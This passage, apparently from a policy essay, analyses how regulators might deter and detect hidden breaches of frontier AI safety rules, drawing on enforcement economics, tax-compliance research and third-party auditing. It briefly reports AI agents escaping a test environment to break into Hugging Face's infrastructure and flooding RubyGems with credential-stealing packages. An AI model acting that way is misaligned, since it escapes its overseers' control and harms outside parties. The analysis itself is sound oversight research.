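A firm that always breaches never leaves the strict group. Its expected fine there is 0.5 × 300 = 150 a period, so S = 150/0.1 = 1,500. In the lenient group it pays less until an inspector catches it, so L is lower, at 1,000.

The third strategy is to breach in the lenient group and comply in the strict one. Each total is the cost of this period plus the discounted cost of wherever the firm will be next:

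L = p₁F₁ + β[(1 − p₁)L + p₁S]

S = c + β[(1 − p₂u)S + p₂uL]

With the numbers put in, these become

L = 10 + 0.72L + 0.18S

S = 200 + 0.495S + 0.405L

and the solution is L ≈ 599 and S ≈ 877.

The remaining strategy, complying in the lenient group and breaching in the strict one, is never the best. A firm in the strict group therefore chooses between expected total costs of about 877 if it complies only there, 1,500 if it always breaches and 2,000 if it always complies. It complies while in the strict group, even though complying costs 200 a period and the expected fine is only 150, because each period of compliance gives it a 45% chance of returning to the lenient group, where its costs are much lower.

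This extra compliance, beyond what the immediate fine would produce, is enforcement leverage. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, gives a general solution from which its size follows. A firm in the strict group complies as long as

c ≤ p₂F₂ + βp₂u(p₂F₂ − p₁F₁)/(1 − β(1 − p₁))

The first term is the expected fine, 150, and the second is the leverage, 202.5. Together they let the regulator get a firm to bear compliance costs of up to about 352, which is more than the largest fine the regulator can impose. A strict-group fine of about 175 is enough to make a firm with compliance costs of 200 comply in that group. Without leverage, the fine would have to be 400.

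Connecticut's experience has other possible explanations. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, suggest that regulators tolerate breaches in one area in exchange for compliance in another. Suppose a firm faces two rules that cost 15 each to obey, and the maximum fine is 10 per rule. If the regulator punishes every breach, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20 in fines. If the regulator offers to ignore one breach as long as the firm obeys the other rule, the firm accepts and pays only the 15 it costs to comply. The regulator can make this bargain without tracking past breaches, but it must be able to check whether the firm is obeying the agreed rule.

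### What happens when detection is rare

Suppose both inspection rates fall to a tenth of their previous levels, to 2% in the lenient group and 5% in the strict one, and nothing else changes.

| Strategy | Total cost from the strict group, original rates | Total cost from the strict group, one-tenth rates |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comply only in the strict group | 877 | 1,492 |
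| Always breach | 1,500 | 150 |

Breaching everywhere is now about ten times cheaper than complying in the strict group. To reverse that, the regulator would have to raise the strict-group fine from 300 to about 2,983, or to 4,000 without leverage. Leverage now cuts the necessary fine by only 25%, compared with 56% at the original inspection rates. At a hundredth of the original rates, the saving is about 4%.

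Leverage fades because an inspector has to visit a firm before it can leave the strict group. At the original inspection rates, a firm that complies in the strict group waits about two periods on average to leave. At a tenth of those rates it waits about 22, and a reward that far off is worth little today. Graduated enforcement multiplies whatever deterrence detection already provides, but the multiplier shrinks towards one as detection becomes rarer, so it doesn't make up for poor detection.

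The low rates, 2% and 5%, happen to match the earlier guesses for the hidden evaluation and the weakened safeguard. If the example is scaled up so that complying costs a developer $50 million per release, the strict-group fine has to be about $746 million, compared with $1 billion without leverage. That is still more than the $600 million that the EU could fine a developer with a turnover of $20 billion.

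Regulators also have less leverage over impatient firms. At the original inspection rates, a firm that values the next period half as much as the current one will bear compliance costs of up to 202.5, so it only just complies. A firm that discounts the future more steeply than that will soon stop complying, and a developer that thinks the next two releases will settle who leads the industry may well be such a firm.

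New York and Illinois get no leverage in this sense. They allow the higher fine for every later violation and offer no way back to the lower one, so the return probability in the model is zero and the second term of the formula disappears. A developer with a record then compares its gain only with the expected fine, as it would in a single encounter.

### Firms in the lenient group still breach

Even when Harrington's scheme works, firms still breach the rules much of the time. In the original example, a firm breaches whenever it is in the lenient group, for five periods on average before an inspector catches it. It then complies for about two periods and starts again, so over the long run it complies about 31% of the time. At the lower inspection rates, the cycle would be fifty periods of breach followed by 22 of compliance, even with a fine large enough to make the strict group work. If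 a period is one model release, the firm would hide fifty evaluations before its first penalty.

The regulator can raise compliance above 31% by making it harder to leave the strict group. If the chance of leaving after a clean inspection falls from 0.9 to 0.25, the firm still complies while in the strict group and now spends 62% of its time there. If the chance falls to 0.1, leaving is too unlikely to justify the cost of complying, and the firm always breaches.

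No such adjustment achieves full compliance. Friesen shows that a firm will comply in the lenient group only if the expected fine there covers the cost of complying, as it would have to without groups. A firm that intends to comply in both groups loses nothing by being transferred, because complying costs the same in each. In the example, the lenient-group fine would have to rise from 50 to 1,000, or to 10,000 at the lower inspection rates, so the regulator would again need Becker's large fine. Friesen suggests that a regulator will probably want full or nearly full compliance for toxic substances, and legislators presumably want the same for rules against AI help with biological weapons.

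Friesen's own scheme is more promising for breaches that nobody sees, because escalation doesn't depend on detecting a first breach. The regulator moves firms into the strict group at random, lets them out only after a clean inspection, and never inspects the lenient group. With the same maximum fine and the same 31% compliance, it would need to inspect a firm in about 9% of periods, compared with 29% in the original example, though Cason and Gangadharan didn't choose their numbers to save inspections. A regulator could pick one developer at random each year for an intensive audit. However, the scheme becomes infeasible when compliance goals or compliance costs are high, and random selection doesn't help if the auditor cannot find a hidden test result.

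### Should the second penalty be higher at all?

Most legal systems punish repeat offenders more severely, but economists have found this surprisingly hard to justify. Emons (2001), in *A Note on the Optimal Punishment for Repeat Offenders*, concluded that the second fine should be lower than the first. Offenders in the model can commit two offences and have limited wealth, so reserving money for the second fine reduces the first. An offender pays the second fine only after paying the first, so the second is less likely to be paid and uses that limited wealth less effectively. The best policy in the model is therefore to take an offender's entire wealth for the first offence and nothing for the second.

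How fines are divided between first and second offences has a large effect on the detection probability needed to deter both. Suppose an offender owns 100 and can commit two offences, gaining 10 from each. If the first fine takes the full 100, a detection probability of 11% deters both offences. Two fines of 50 require 20%. Fines of 25 and then 75, the same ratio as New York's, require 40%, because an offender who plans only one offence risks no more than 25.

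Limited wealth does not restrain fines on frontier developers. A company with $20 billion in revenue can easily pay $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a second, so raising the second fine does not require lowering the first. But this alone does not justify a higher second fine. Emons notes that where the law caps each fine separately, the best policy is typically to charge the maximum every time. New York could have set $3 million for the first violation as well.

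Accidental violations provide a better argument for rising fines. *Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders* (Emons, 2007) presents a later model in which law-abiding people sometimes commit the offence by mistake. In this model, penalties should rise with each offence if the gain from offending is large, and fall if it is small. Rising penalties make honesty more attractive because an honest company that slips once pays only the lower fine. The argument fits the weakened safeguard quite well, since the gains in frontier AI are large and an engineer could easily loosen a filter by accident during an update, but it fits the hidden evaluation badly because managers don't leave out an alarming result by mistake.

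The risk of wrongful fines is another reason to raise penalties with each breach. In the earlier example, a developer in breach has a 10% chance of being fined and a compliant one has a 4% chance, so a single fine is two and a half times as likely for the developer in breach. Two fines in a row are more than six times as likely (1% against 0.16%), so a regulator can punish the second with more confidence.

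Miceli (2012), in *Escalating Interest in Escalating Penalties*, models a regulator that doesn't know how much each offender gains. Some gain little, some gain a lot, and some gain so much that no penalty will stop them. Punishing people costs the state money, and a heavy first penalty wastes it on those who will offend anyway. It can therefore be better to let the first offence go and threaten a heavy penalty for the second. But everybody commits the first offence under that policy, so it is better only if the harm from each offence is small relative to the cost of punishing. When the harm is large, the better policy in Miceli's model is a heavy first penalty and no second one. This counts against leniency for first breaches of rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

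Dana (2001), in *Rethinking the Puzzle of Escalating Penalties for Repeat Offenders*, objects to escalating penalties because repeat offenders are easier to catch. If an offence does $200 of damage and the chance of detection is 20%, a harm-based fine is $1,000. If a past record raises that chance to 30%, the fine falls to about $667. Dana thinks the argument is strongest for regulatory breaches that stay hidden unless someone audits, because officials choose whom to audit largely by past record. An investigator who has already handled one hidden evaluation at a developer also knows where it keeps its test logs and which staff will talk.

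Dana's argument counts against rising fines but not against rising scrutiny. In Harrington's model, the strict group faces tougher enforcement partly through more frequent inspections, which raise the expected penalty even if the fine stays the same. Dana's fines are also based on harm, so they may be too low to enforce a prohibition. Companies learn too. A developer caught through its internal messages will write fewer of them, which would lower the chance of detection and call for a higher fine.

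Dana also offers two defences of rising fines. A first conviction does most of the damage to a company's reputation, so later fines may have to rise to keep the total punishment for each offence the same. Escalation also makes clear to people that an act is wrong, not merely something they can do if they pay the fine, and some of them will obey for that reason.

A company's long record of violations may also be a sign that sanctions don't change its behavior. Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that a regulator with few resources should use them where companies will respond, and it isn't clear that frequent violators respond more than occasional ones.

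### Unknown costs and permanent suspicion

Harrington's model assumes that the regulator knows the cost of compliance and that all firms are alike. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted: A Reconsideration under Asymmetric Information*, found that Harrington's results may not hold without these assumptions. In the example, firms with compliance costs below 10 comply in both groups, firms with costs between 10 and about 352 comply only in the strict group, and firms with higher costs never comply. A regulator that believes the cost is 200 when it is 400 will therefore have persistent violators in both groups. In an industry with thousands of plants, such errors might partly cancel out. With a handful of developers, whose gains from an early release change from month to month and are known only to them, one bad estimate could leave the scheme with no effect on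 the company that matters most.

A regulator could try to offset such errors with a harsher threat. In 1984 the economist Joseph Greenberg proposed a third group for taxpayers who offend again while under strict scrutiny in the second. The tax office audits everyone in the third group every period, and they can never leave. Taxpayers in the second group comply to avoid this, so few ever enter the third and the tax office needs few audits overall. Cason and Gangadharan note that adding the third group can cut violations dramatically, but only if inspectors make no mistakes. If inspectors sometimes find a compliant firm in breach, every firm eventually collects enough wrongful findings to land in the permanent group, and the regulator ends up inspecting everyone all the time.

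Permanent inspection would be ruinously expensive for a tax office, but a regulator with five or six frontier developers might be able to afford it, and some legislators might prefer it from the start. A company under permanent inspection can no longer earn better treatment, however, so its behaviour would depend entirely on what the inspectors can find and how large a fine they can impose.

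## The case for cooperation before punishment

Large fines and rising fines both rely on a company's fear of getting caught, so the compliance they produce, called enforced compliance, weakens when regulators catch few breaches. A company may also comply willingly, even when nobody is watching, because it accepts a rule or trusts the authority behind it. Some researchers argue that regulators should build this willing compliance first and keep penalties for companies that won't cooperate.

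### Trust and power

*Enforced versus voluntary tax compliance* (Kirchler, Hoelzl and Wahl, 2008) gives the best-known account of the two kinds of compliance, called the "slippery slope" framework. In this framework, compliance depends on taxpayers' beliefs about the tax office's power and their trust in it. Power is their belief that the office can detect evasion and punish it noticeably. Trust is their general opinion that the office means well and works for the common good. More power produces more enforced compliance, and more trust produces more voluntary compliance.

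Plotted against power and trust, compliance forms a surface with four corners:

| | Weak power | Strong power |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Lowest compliance: people evade whenever it pays | High compliance, because people fear detection |
| High trust | High compliance, because people feel they ought to contribute | High compliance, which most people would offer without the threat |

Compliance is lowest when trust and power are both at their minimum. If either one rises from there while the other stays put, compliance increases, steeply at first and then more slowly. Trust makes the most difference when the authority's power is weak and none when power is at its maximum, because the authority can then force everyone to comply. If detection probabilities in frontier AI are anywhere near the 2% and 5% guessed earlier, regulators' power is weak, and under the framework trust has its largest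 effect in that situation.

The name refers to a downward pull between the corners. Suppose a developer that has come to distrust the European Commission reads a routine request for information as an accusation and has its lawyers answer as narrowly as they can. The Commission notices and sends a longer request, and the developer concludes that officials have singled it out. In the hidden evaluation case, a narrow answer is enough to conceal the bad result. Kirchler and colleagues think an upward spiral is also possible but slower, since trust is harder to gain than to lose.

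### When power builds trust and when it destroys it

Punishing a cheat can reassure honest taxpayers, but it can also offend them. To explain the difference, *Tax authorities' interaction with taxpayers* (Gangl, Hofmann and Kirchler, 2015) separates coercive power, which works through punishments and rewards, from legitimate power, which works through expertise, useful information and an accepted right to give instructions. An authority can have one kind of power, both or neither.

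They also distinguish trust based on reasons from trust based on habit. Coercion destroys habitual trust, because someone who faces an audit starts to calculate. Its effect on reasoned trust depends on legitimacy. If people think the authority is competent and fair, they see its penalties as protection from cheats and trust it more. Otherwise, the penalties look random and they trust it less.

On this account, fining a developer for the hidden evaluation, on clear proof, could raise other developers' trust in the regulator, but fining one for an engineer's accidental loosening of a filter would probably lower it if the developer's framework promised only "appropriate" filtering. Very small fines may also do damage. Kirchler and colleagues suggest that honest taxpayers see them as a sign that the authority can't control wrongdoers, which gives even those who prefer persuasion a reason to oppose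 California's $1 million cap.

People who comply only out of fear start to evade the rules once the authority weakens, and free-riders can exploit an authority that relies on habitual trust if it never seems to punish anyone. Gangl and colleagues therefore recommend moving from coercion towards professional, supportive service while keeping penalties available. Their paper is theoretical, although experiments and surveys support parts of it.

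Much of an authority's legitimacy comes from how it treats people. The psychologist Tom Tyler developed this idea for police and courts, including in *Procedural Justice, Legitimacy, and the Effective Rule of Law* (2003). People judge whether they could give their side, whether officials were consistent, impartial, accurate and respectful, and whether someone else can correct a mistake. Tyler holds that these judgments influence later obedience more than the outcome of the case does, according to *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* by Rorie, Simpson and colleagues. The EU's procedure has some of these features on paper, since the Commission must hear a provider before fining it and the Court of Justice can cancel the fine.

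Valerie Braithwaite uses the term "motivational postures" for the attitudes through which regulated parties show how much distance they want from an authority. Kirchler and colleagues describe four such postures among taxpayers. Committed taxpayers believe in the system, and capitulating ones give in because the tax office has legal authority. Resistant taxpayers are unwilling to cooperate, while disengaged ones reject the system entirely, so persuasion no longer works on them.

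Braithwaite first saw these postures among nursing home directors facing inspectors, so they are not limited to individual taxpayers. *The threat of taxation* (Braithwaite, Murphy and Reinhart, 2005) recounts that relations between directors and inspectors often broke down and later recovered. They recovered mostly where the dispute was about the inspection process and the inspectors had given directors a chance to make changes, but not where directors had lost hope in the system and its goals.

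### Why hidden breaches might call for cooperation

Applied to AI safety rules, the argument has three premises:

1. Where regulators see few breaches, most compliance has to be willing.
2. Companies comply willingly when they think the regulator treats them fairly.
3. Early coercion damages that willingness.

If all three hold, a regulator should begin with advice, explanation and dialogue, and punish those who refuse to cooperate. The enforcement pyramid also starts with persuasion, partly because it is cheap. Here persuasion is also meant to change what companies do when no regulator can see them.

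Tax offices face the same problem. Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, points out that compliance depends on taxpayers' self-discipline and commitment because chances to stray are so close at hand. In the earlier AI example, suppose a crackdown doubles the chance of detecting the hidden evaluation from 2% to 4%. Even with the $600 million maximum fine, the expected penalty rises only from $12 million to $24 million, still well below the $50 million gain, so the crackdown doesn't force anyone to comply. If it also antagonizes a developer that would otherwise have disclosed the result, it makes things worse. This argument no longer holds once inspectors can raise the chance of detection above the 8.3% threshold calculated earlier.

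Willing compliance also covers conduct that no rule requires. Kirchler and colleagues note that audits may limit illegal evasion but do little about legal avoidance, and Gangl and colleagues expect committed taxpayers to follow the spirit of the law. The AI equivalent of legal avoidance is promising very little in a safety framework, and larger fines may encourage developers to do this. A willing developer would make specific promises and run tests that could produce alarming results, even if they weren't in its framework.

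The link between fair treatment and willing compliance is weaker. A developer may test whether its models can help build biological weapons because its staff fear those weapons. It would run the tests however the regulator treated it, so cooperation would add little. Fair treatment matters more for duties that a company considers pointless, such as paperwork, or for its readiness to volunteer information.

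The claim about early coercion also needs narrowing. Gangl and colleagues argue that coercion damages reasoned trust only when it lacks legitimacy, so the argument counts more against illegitimate early penalties than against early penalties in general. They also suggest that coercion can be a starting point where both trust and power are low. If frontier developers already distrust their regulators, it is not obvious that dialogue should come first.

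None of these researchers wants a regulator without sanctions. Kirchler and colleagues say outright that their approach is not lax, and Braithwaite and colleagues want punishment as a backup if persuasion fails.

### Europe's cooperative year

The EU has tried a version of cooperation before punishment. The AI Act's duties began in August 2025, but the Commission did not gain the power to fine until August 2026. During that year, providers could sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how to meet the duties. Independent experts helped write it, and the Commission approved it. Providers that did not sign could show compliance in another way.

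In return, the Commission told signatories that they could count on "increased trust" and that it would focus its enforcement on monitoring whether they kept to the code, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. This was a promise about how the Commission would use its powers, not immunity from fines. The slippery slope framework concerns the taxpayer's trust in the authority, whereas here the Commission was offering to trust the companies, presumably hoping that they would trust it too.

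Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, saw that year's supervision first-hand and calls it "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler is a good witness to the tone of supervision, but is less well placed to know how many breaches the AI Office missed.

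Incident reports give limited evidence of what companies did. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, which had signed the code, told the AI Office, although the Act's definition of a serious incident may not have required it to. But it had not reported an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The code asks signatories to report a "serious cybersecurity breach" that their models lead to, so whether OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident depends on how serious it was. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report it, and warns that competitive concerns could make a provider less open.

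### Do companies behave like taxpayers?

Most of the theory concerns individuals. *Trust, Power, and Tax Compliance*, for example, supports the slippery slope framework with a survey of 476 self-employed people, who decide for themselves what to report. At a frontier developer, by contrast, the person who deals with the AI Office may have no say over which test results the company publishes.

Nuclear safety provides some evidence for cooperation. Braithwaite and Braithwaite's *An Evolving Compliance Model for Tax Enforcement* cites research in which compliance improved after a shift from enforcing rules towards self-regulation by the industry as a community. The example is encouraging because the potential harm is catastrophic. But an accident at one nuclear plant threatens every other operator's business, so operators have a strong reason to watch each other. Frontier AI developers share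 that interest only in part, and they are also racing to release better models.

Rorie and colleagues tested Tyler's theory on 717 American professionals with environmental responsibilities, about 12% of those they could reach. Participants read short scenarios about a manager and estimated the chance that they would act the same way. Those who felt bound to obey even laws they thought wrong were less willing to ignore a regulator's compliance order, but this belief made no clear difference to their willingness to release toxins into a waterway or ignore the labelling rules for hazardous waste.

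This counts against the case for cooperation. The regulator is already watching a company under a compliance order, whereas an illegal discharge is closer to the hidden evaluation. Rorie and colleagues conclude that fairness and legitimacy matter only when managers deal directly with regulators. Frontier developers deal directly with the AI Office, but the theory works only if fairness and legitimacy also affect conduct that the office never sees. The study is not a decisive test, however, because it measured how much people valued fair procedure in general, not how fairly a regulator had treated them.

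Competition is a further difficulty. A taxpayer who pays in full while a neighbour cheats loses only the tax, but a developer that delays a release by disclosing a bad result may lose its customers to a rival that hid one. Even a developer that wants to comply may need assurance that its rivals are complying, which a friendly regulator can't honestly give when breaches are hidden. In the scenarios, telling participants that an offence would strengthen the company's competitive position had no clear effect overall, but none of them stood to lose any business. Rorie and colleagues also cite a study of Oregon firms in which competitive pressure did contribute to violations.

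Cooperation can also lead to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Rorie and colleagues mention that local authorities may prefer cooperation because they don't want to punish businesses that support the local economy. The AI Office depends on a few developers for much of what it knows about their models, so its officials have reason to stay on good terms with them. Capture is hard to spot when breaches are hidden, because a captured regulator and one whose trust is well placed will both report cordial meetings and few violations.

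Defenders of cooperation can reply that companies consist of people, many of whom have professional norms. *Promoting Employee Policy Adherence and Rule Following in Work Settings* (Tyler, 2005) drew on surveys of 540 staff at a bank and 4,430 workers across the United States, according to the Institute for Public Relations' *Employee Rule Adherence*. Employees' ethical values influenced whether they followed rules more than sanctions did, and those values were strongly linked to following rules when nobody was monitoring. Incentives accounted for only about 10% of the variation in behaviour. If safety engineers are similar, a regulator that earns their respect may influence decisions it never hears about.

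But the rules in those surveys were the employer's own. An employee who thinks the company deserves obedience may also obey an instruction to leave out a result. Tyler explicitly excludes companies whose leaders create an unethical climate for personal profit. Volkswagen employed many professional engineers but still installed software that let diesel cars pass emissions tests while producing up to forty times more pollution on the road.

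In Rorie and colleagues' scenarios, people were more willing to offend overall when a supervisor asked them to, and less willing when they thought the act would endanger human lives. The team that ran the hidden evaluation would feel both pressures, because a manager would be telling them to leave out a result that suggests the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

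## The case for making breaches easier to see

If a regulator never finds out about a breach, it doesn't matter how large the fine is or how steeply fines rise for repeat breaches. A cooperative regulator may still persuade some developers to comply, but it can't tell which ones have. Some reformers therefore want regulators to make breaches easier to detect before working out the schedule of sanctions.

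In Europe, the existing fines could be enough to deter a breach like the hidden evaluation if detection improved. In California, better detection would achieve little by itself, because the maximum fine is much smaller than the gain from such a breach.

### What an outside audit can find

An auditor can look at test logs and filter settings that the public never sees, but how much the auditor learns depends on how much the company has to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), ranging from one where auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust to one where they take almost nothing on trust.

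| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | One system, through its programming interface, and a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months | Samples of test logs, records of decisions, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
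| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Any system or decision, and internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Tricks that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 auditors might run their own test on biological weapons and get an alarming result, but they wouldn't learn that the company had already seen one like it. AAL-2 auditors repeat some of the company's own evaluations and can catch it cherry-picking results, which is very close to what happens in the hidden evaluation. However, if they sample one test in five, they have a one in five chance of picking the test with the bad result, and managers who expect an audit may have kept that test out of the logs. Brundage and colleagues expect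 auditors to detect most concealment only at AAL-3.

The weakened safeguard is hard to catch because it can happen after an audit. An audit in March can't catch a filter that an engineer loosens in June. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift", and recommend automated monitoring of settings that change quickly, with certificates that lapse when the system changes materially. Suppose such monitoring raises the chance of noticing the change from 0.4 to 0.9, and the chance of proving it from 0.25 to 0.8, because a log records the old and new settings. If the chance of a sanction stays at 0.5, the chance that the breach is noticed, proved and sanctioned rises from 5% to 36%. The fine needed to deter a $50 million breach then falls from $1 billion to about $139 million.

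Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though both might be ready in 2027 if investment began soon. They also estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI.

Auditors also have reason to avoid the riskiest models. A developer whose share price falls after a critical report could sue the auditor, usually a much smaller organization. Independent researchers who probe a model for weaknesses can lose their accounts for breaking the terms of service. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbor, a legal protection against lawsuits and suspensions for auditors and researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. They do not extend it to developers, and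 they warn against giving developers broad protection from liability in return for a shallow audit.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois's audit duty. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. Each year the developer must hire an independent auditor with technical expertise in frontier safety to check its compliance with the act and its internal controls. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain each deviation. Within 30 days the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary, and send it to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency.

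The act calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues note that nobody has yet agreed on detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. An Illinois audit could therefore resemble AAL-1, which would miss the hidden evaluation, or AAL-2, which might find it. A developer could also refuse to commission an audit and risk a $1 million penalty, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit. But a missing report is far easier to detect than the breaches an audit is supposed to find.

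### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In Illinois the developer picks its own auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which has required heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors since 1996. Auditors visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, which in most cases was less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so auditors were probably skipping some of them.

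Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose half the plants for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee that covered the cost of measuring.
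- An independent agency made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of readings again.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate they were.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just within it. The new system cut these false passes by 80%. The same auditors reported more truthfully at plants under the new system than at their other plants, so the improvement didn't come from using better auditors. Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut the most. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

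This is strong evidence that incentives affect what auditors report, and that companies respond. We can't tell which of the four parts mattered, since every plant in the new system got all of them. The repeat visits would be harder to copy in AI. An inspector can measure the same chimney two weeks later, but nobody can check an evaluation that the auditor never heard about. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, whereas an honest audit in Illinois leads at most to a lawsuit over a few million dollars.

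*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, borrows the basic idea. Government examiners would do all the auditing at first. If a market of accredited private auditors emerged, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and auditors would have to rotate. In the last phase, the developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another, and a marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that insurers or an industry levy could pay for audits, but they think there is too little evidence to recommend any one model. Financial auditors often limit each client to 10% or 15% of their fees, but AI auditors might be unable to do this because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

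### Insiders, incidents and records

The team that ran a hidden evaluation already knows about it, while an auditor has to look in the right place to find it. Illinois bars developers from using contracts or policies to stop covered employees from disclosing breaches of its act, and from retaliating against those who do. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. California's law also protects whistleblowers.

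If five people know about the bad result and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 23%. With the earlier guesses for proof (0.8) and sanction (0.5), the detection probability rises from 2% to 9%, just above the 8.3% at which the EU's maximum fine deters the breach. If the company lets only two people see the result, the detection probability drops to about 4%. These estimates are too high, because colleagues with the same managers and the same shares in the company won't decide independently.

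Legal protection doesn't compensate an engineer whom no other laboratory will hire, so some reformers want to pay whistleblowers. If a law gave them 20% of the fine, a tip about a first violation in California would earn at most $200,000. In the EU, the same share of a $600 million fine would be $120 million. Large rewards can encourage weak accusations and lead employees to wait for a small breach to grow before reporting it. They also do little about unintentional breaches, such as when an engineer loosens a filter without having read the published promise.

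Incident reports come too late for either hypothetical breach, but they can prompt the regulator to investigate. Under ARI's plan, an incident or a whistleblower's disclosure could trigger a special examination, and investigators who ask why a model helped an attacker may well find the loosened filter. But the company decides what to report, and if reports lead to investigations, the company has a reason to interpret "incident" narrowly.

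Compulsory records would do more to help prove a breach. A law could require developers to log every capability evaluation before running it and every change to a safeguard. If a developer then hid an evaluation, the log would contain an entry with no published result. Scientists register their studies in advance for much the same reason. Staff could still run a test outside the logging system, and other records might not expose them. Compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its processors, can help reveal an undisclosed training run, but asking a finished model a few thousand questions uses too little computing power to stand out.

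Tax offices get much of their information from employers and banks, and AI regulators could look for similar third parties. A cloud provider could report that a developer had started a large training run, but not what the developer later asked the model. Some developers also own their data centers, so they have no cloud provider to report on them. Customers can see when a filter changes, but biology labs that found the old filter annoying are unlikely to complain about the new one. Outside researchers are more likely to report the change if a safe harbor protects them from losing their accounts.

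### A lower penalty for confessing

A company that confesses saves the authority the trouble of noticing and proving the breach. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out what it would take to get a confession. Let p be the detection probability, s the sanction when the authority discovers a breach, and r the sanction when the company reports it. A company that cares only about money confesses if

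r ≤ p × s

The authority should therefore set the fine for a company that confesses at or slightly below the expected penalty. Breaking the rule still costs about the same, so deterrence hardly changes, but the authority no longer has to investigate companies that confess. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known amount instead of risking a larger fine. The following numbers assume the EU's $600 million maximum and a breach worth $50 million.

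| Detection probability | Most a company would pay to confess | Profit from breaching and confessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $50 million |
| 2% | $12 million | $38 million |
| 5% | $30 million | $20 million |
| 10% | $60 million | None: a loss of $10 million |

At 5%, an offer of $29 million would get a confession, but the company would still be $21 million better off for having broken the rule. The confession would still improve safety, because an authority that hears about the bad test result can act before anyone misuses the model. If the authority had no chance of finding the breach itself, nobody would pay anything to confess.

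Companies also know more than the regulator about their own chances of being caught. If the authority assumes a detection probability of 5% and asks for $29 million for a confession, a developer that puts its own risk at 2% expects to lose only $12 million by staying silent. Kaplow and Shavell give this as one reason some offenders never confess. Companies will therefore tend to report the breaches that the regulator had a fair chance of finding anyway.

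If the authority fines reported breaches in full, it needs a separate penalty for hiding them. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, modelled firms in this position. In a simple version, a company that reports a breach pays the fine F for certain, while one that hides it has a probability p of paying F plus an extra penalty G. Honesty is cheaper only if

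G ≥ F(1 − p)/p

With a fine of $1 million and a detection probability of 5%, the extra penalty has to be at least $19 million. If legislators triple the fine, that minimum rises to $57 million. Harford found the same conflict in the full model, where a higher fine reduces pollution but is also likely to make firms under-report more of it. In California, a false statement about the breach would be a further violation, which adds at most $1 million.

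Competition authorities have the most experience with confessions. Members of a cartel, a group of companies that secretly fix prices or share out markets, can escape punishment by being the first to confess. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, analysed every American cartel indictment and similar charge over 20 years and found results consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. Nobody can count the cartels that stay secret, so this kind of evidence is always indirect.

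Every member of a cartel has partners who might betray it. In a laboratory experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and their colleagues, the first player to report a cartel got immunity. High fines then strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of discovering them without a report, apparently because players feared that their partners would report. Without immunity, the chance of detection mattered more. A frontier developer that hides an evaluation has no partner company to distrust, only its own employees. Immunity and rewards for individual staff would therefore be closer to the cartel programmes than a reduced penalty for the company.

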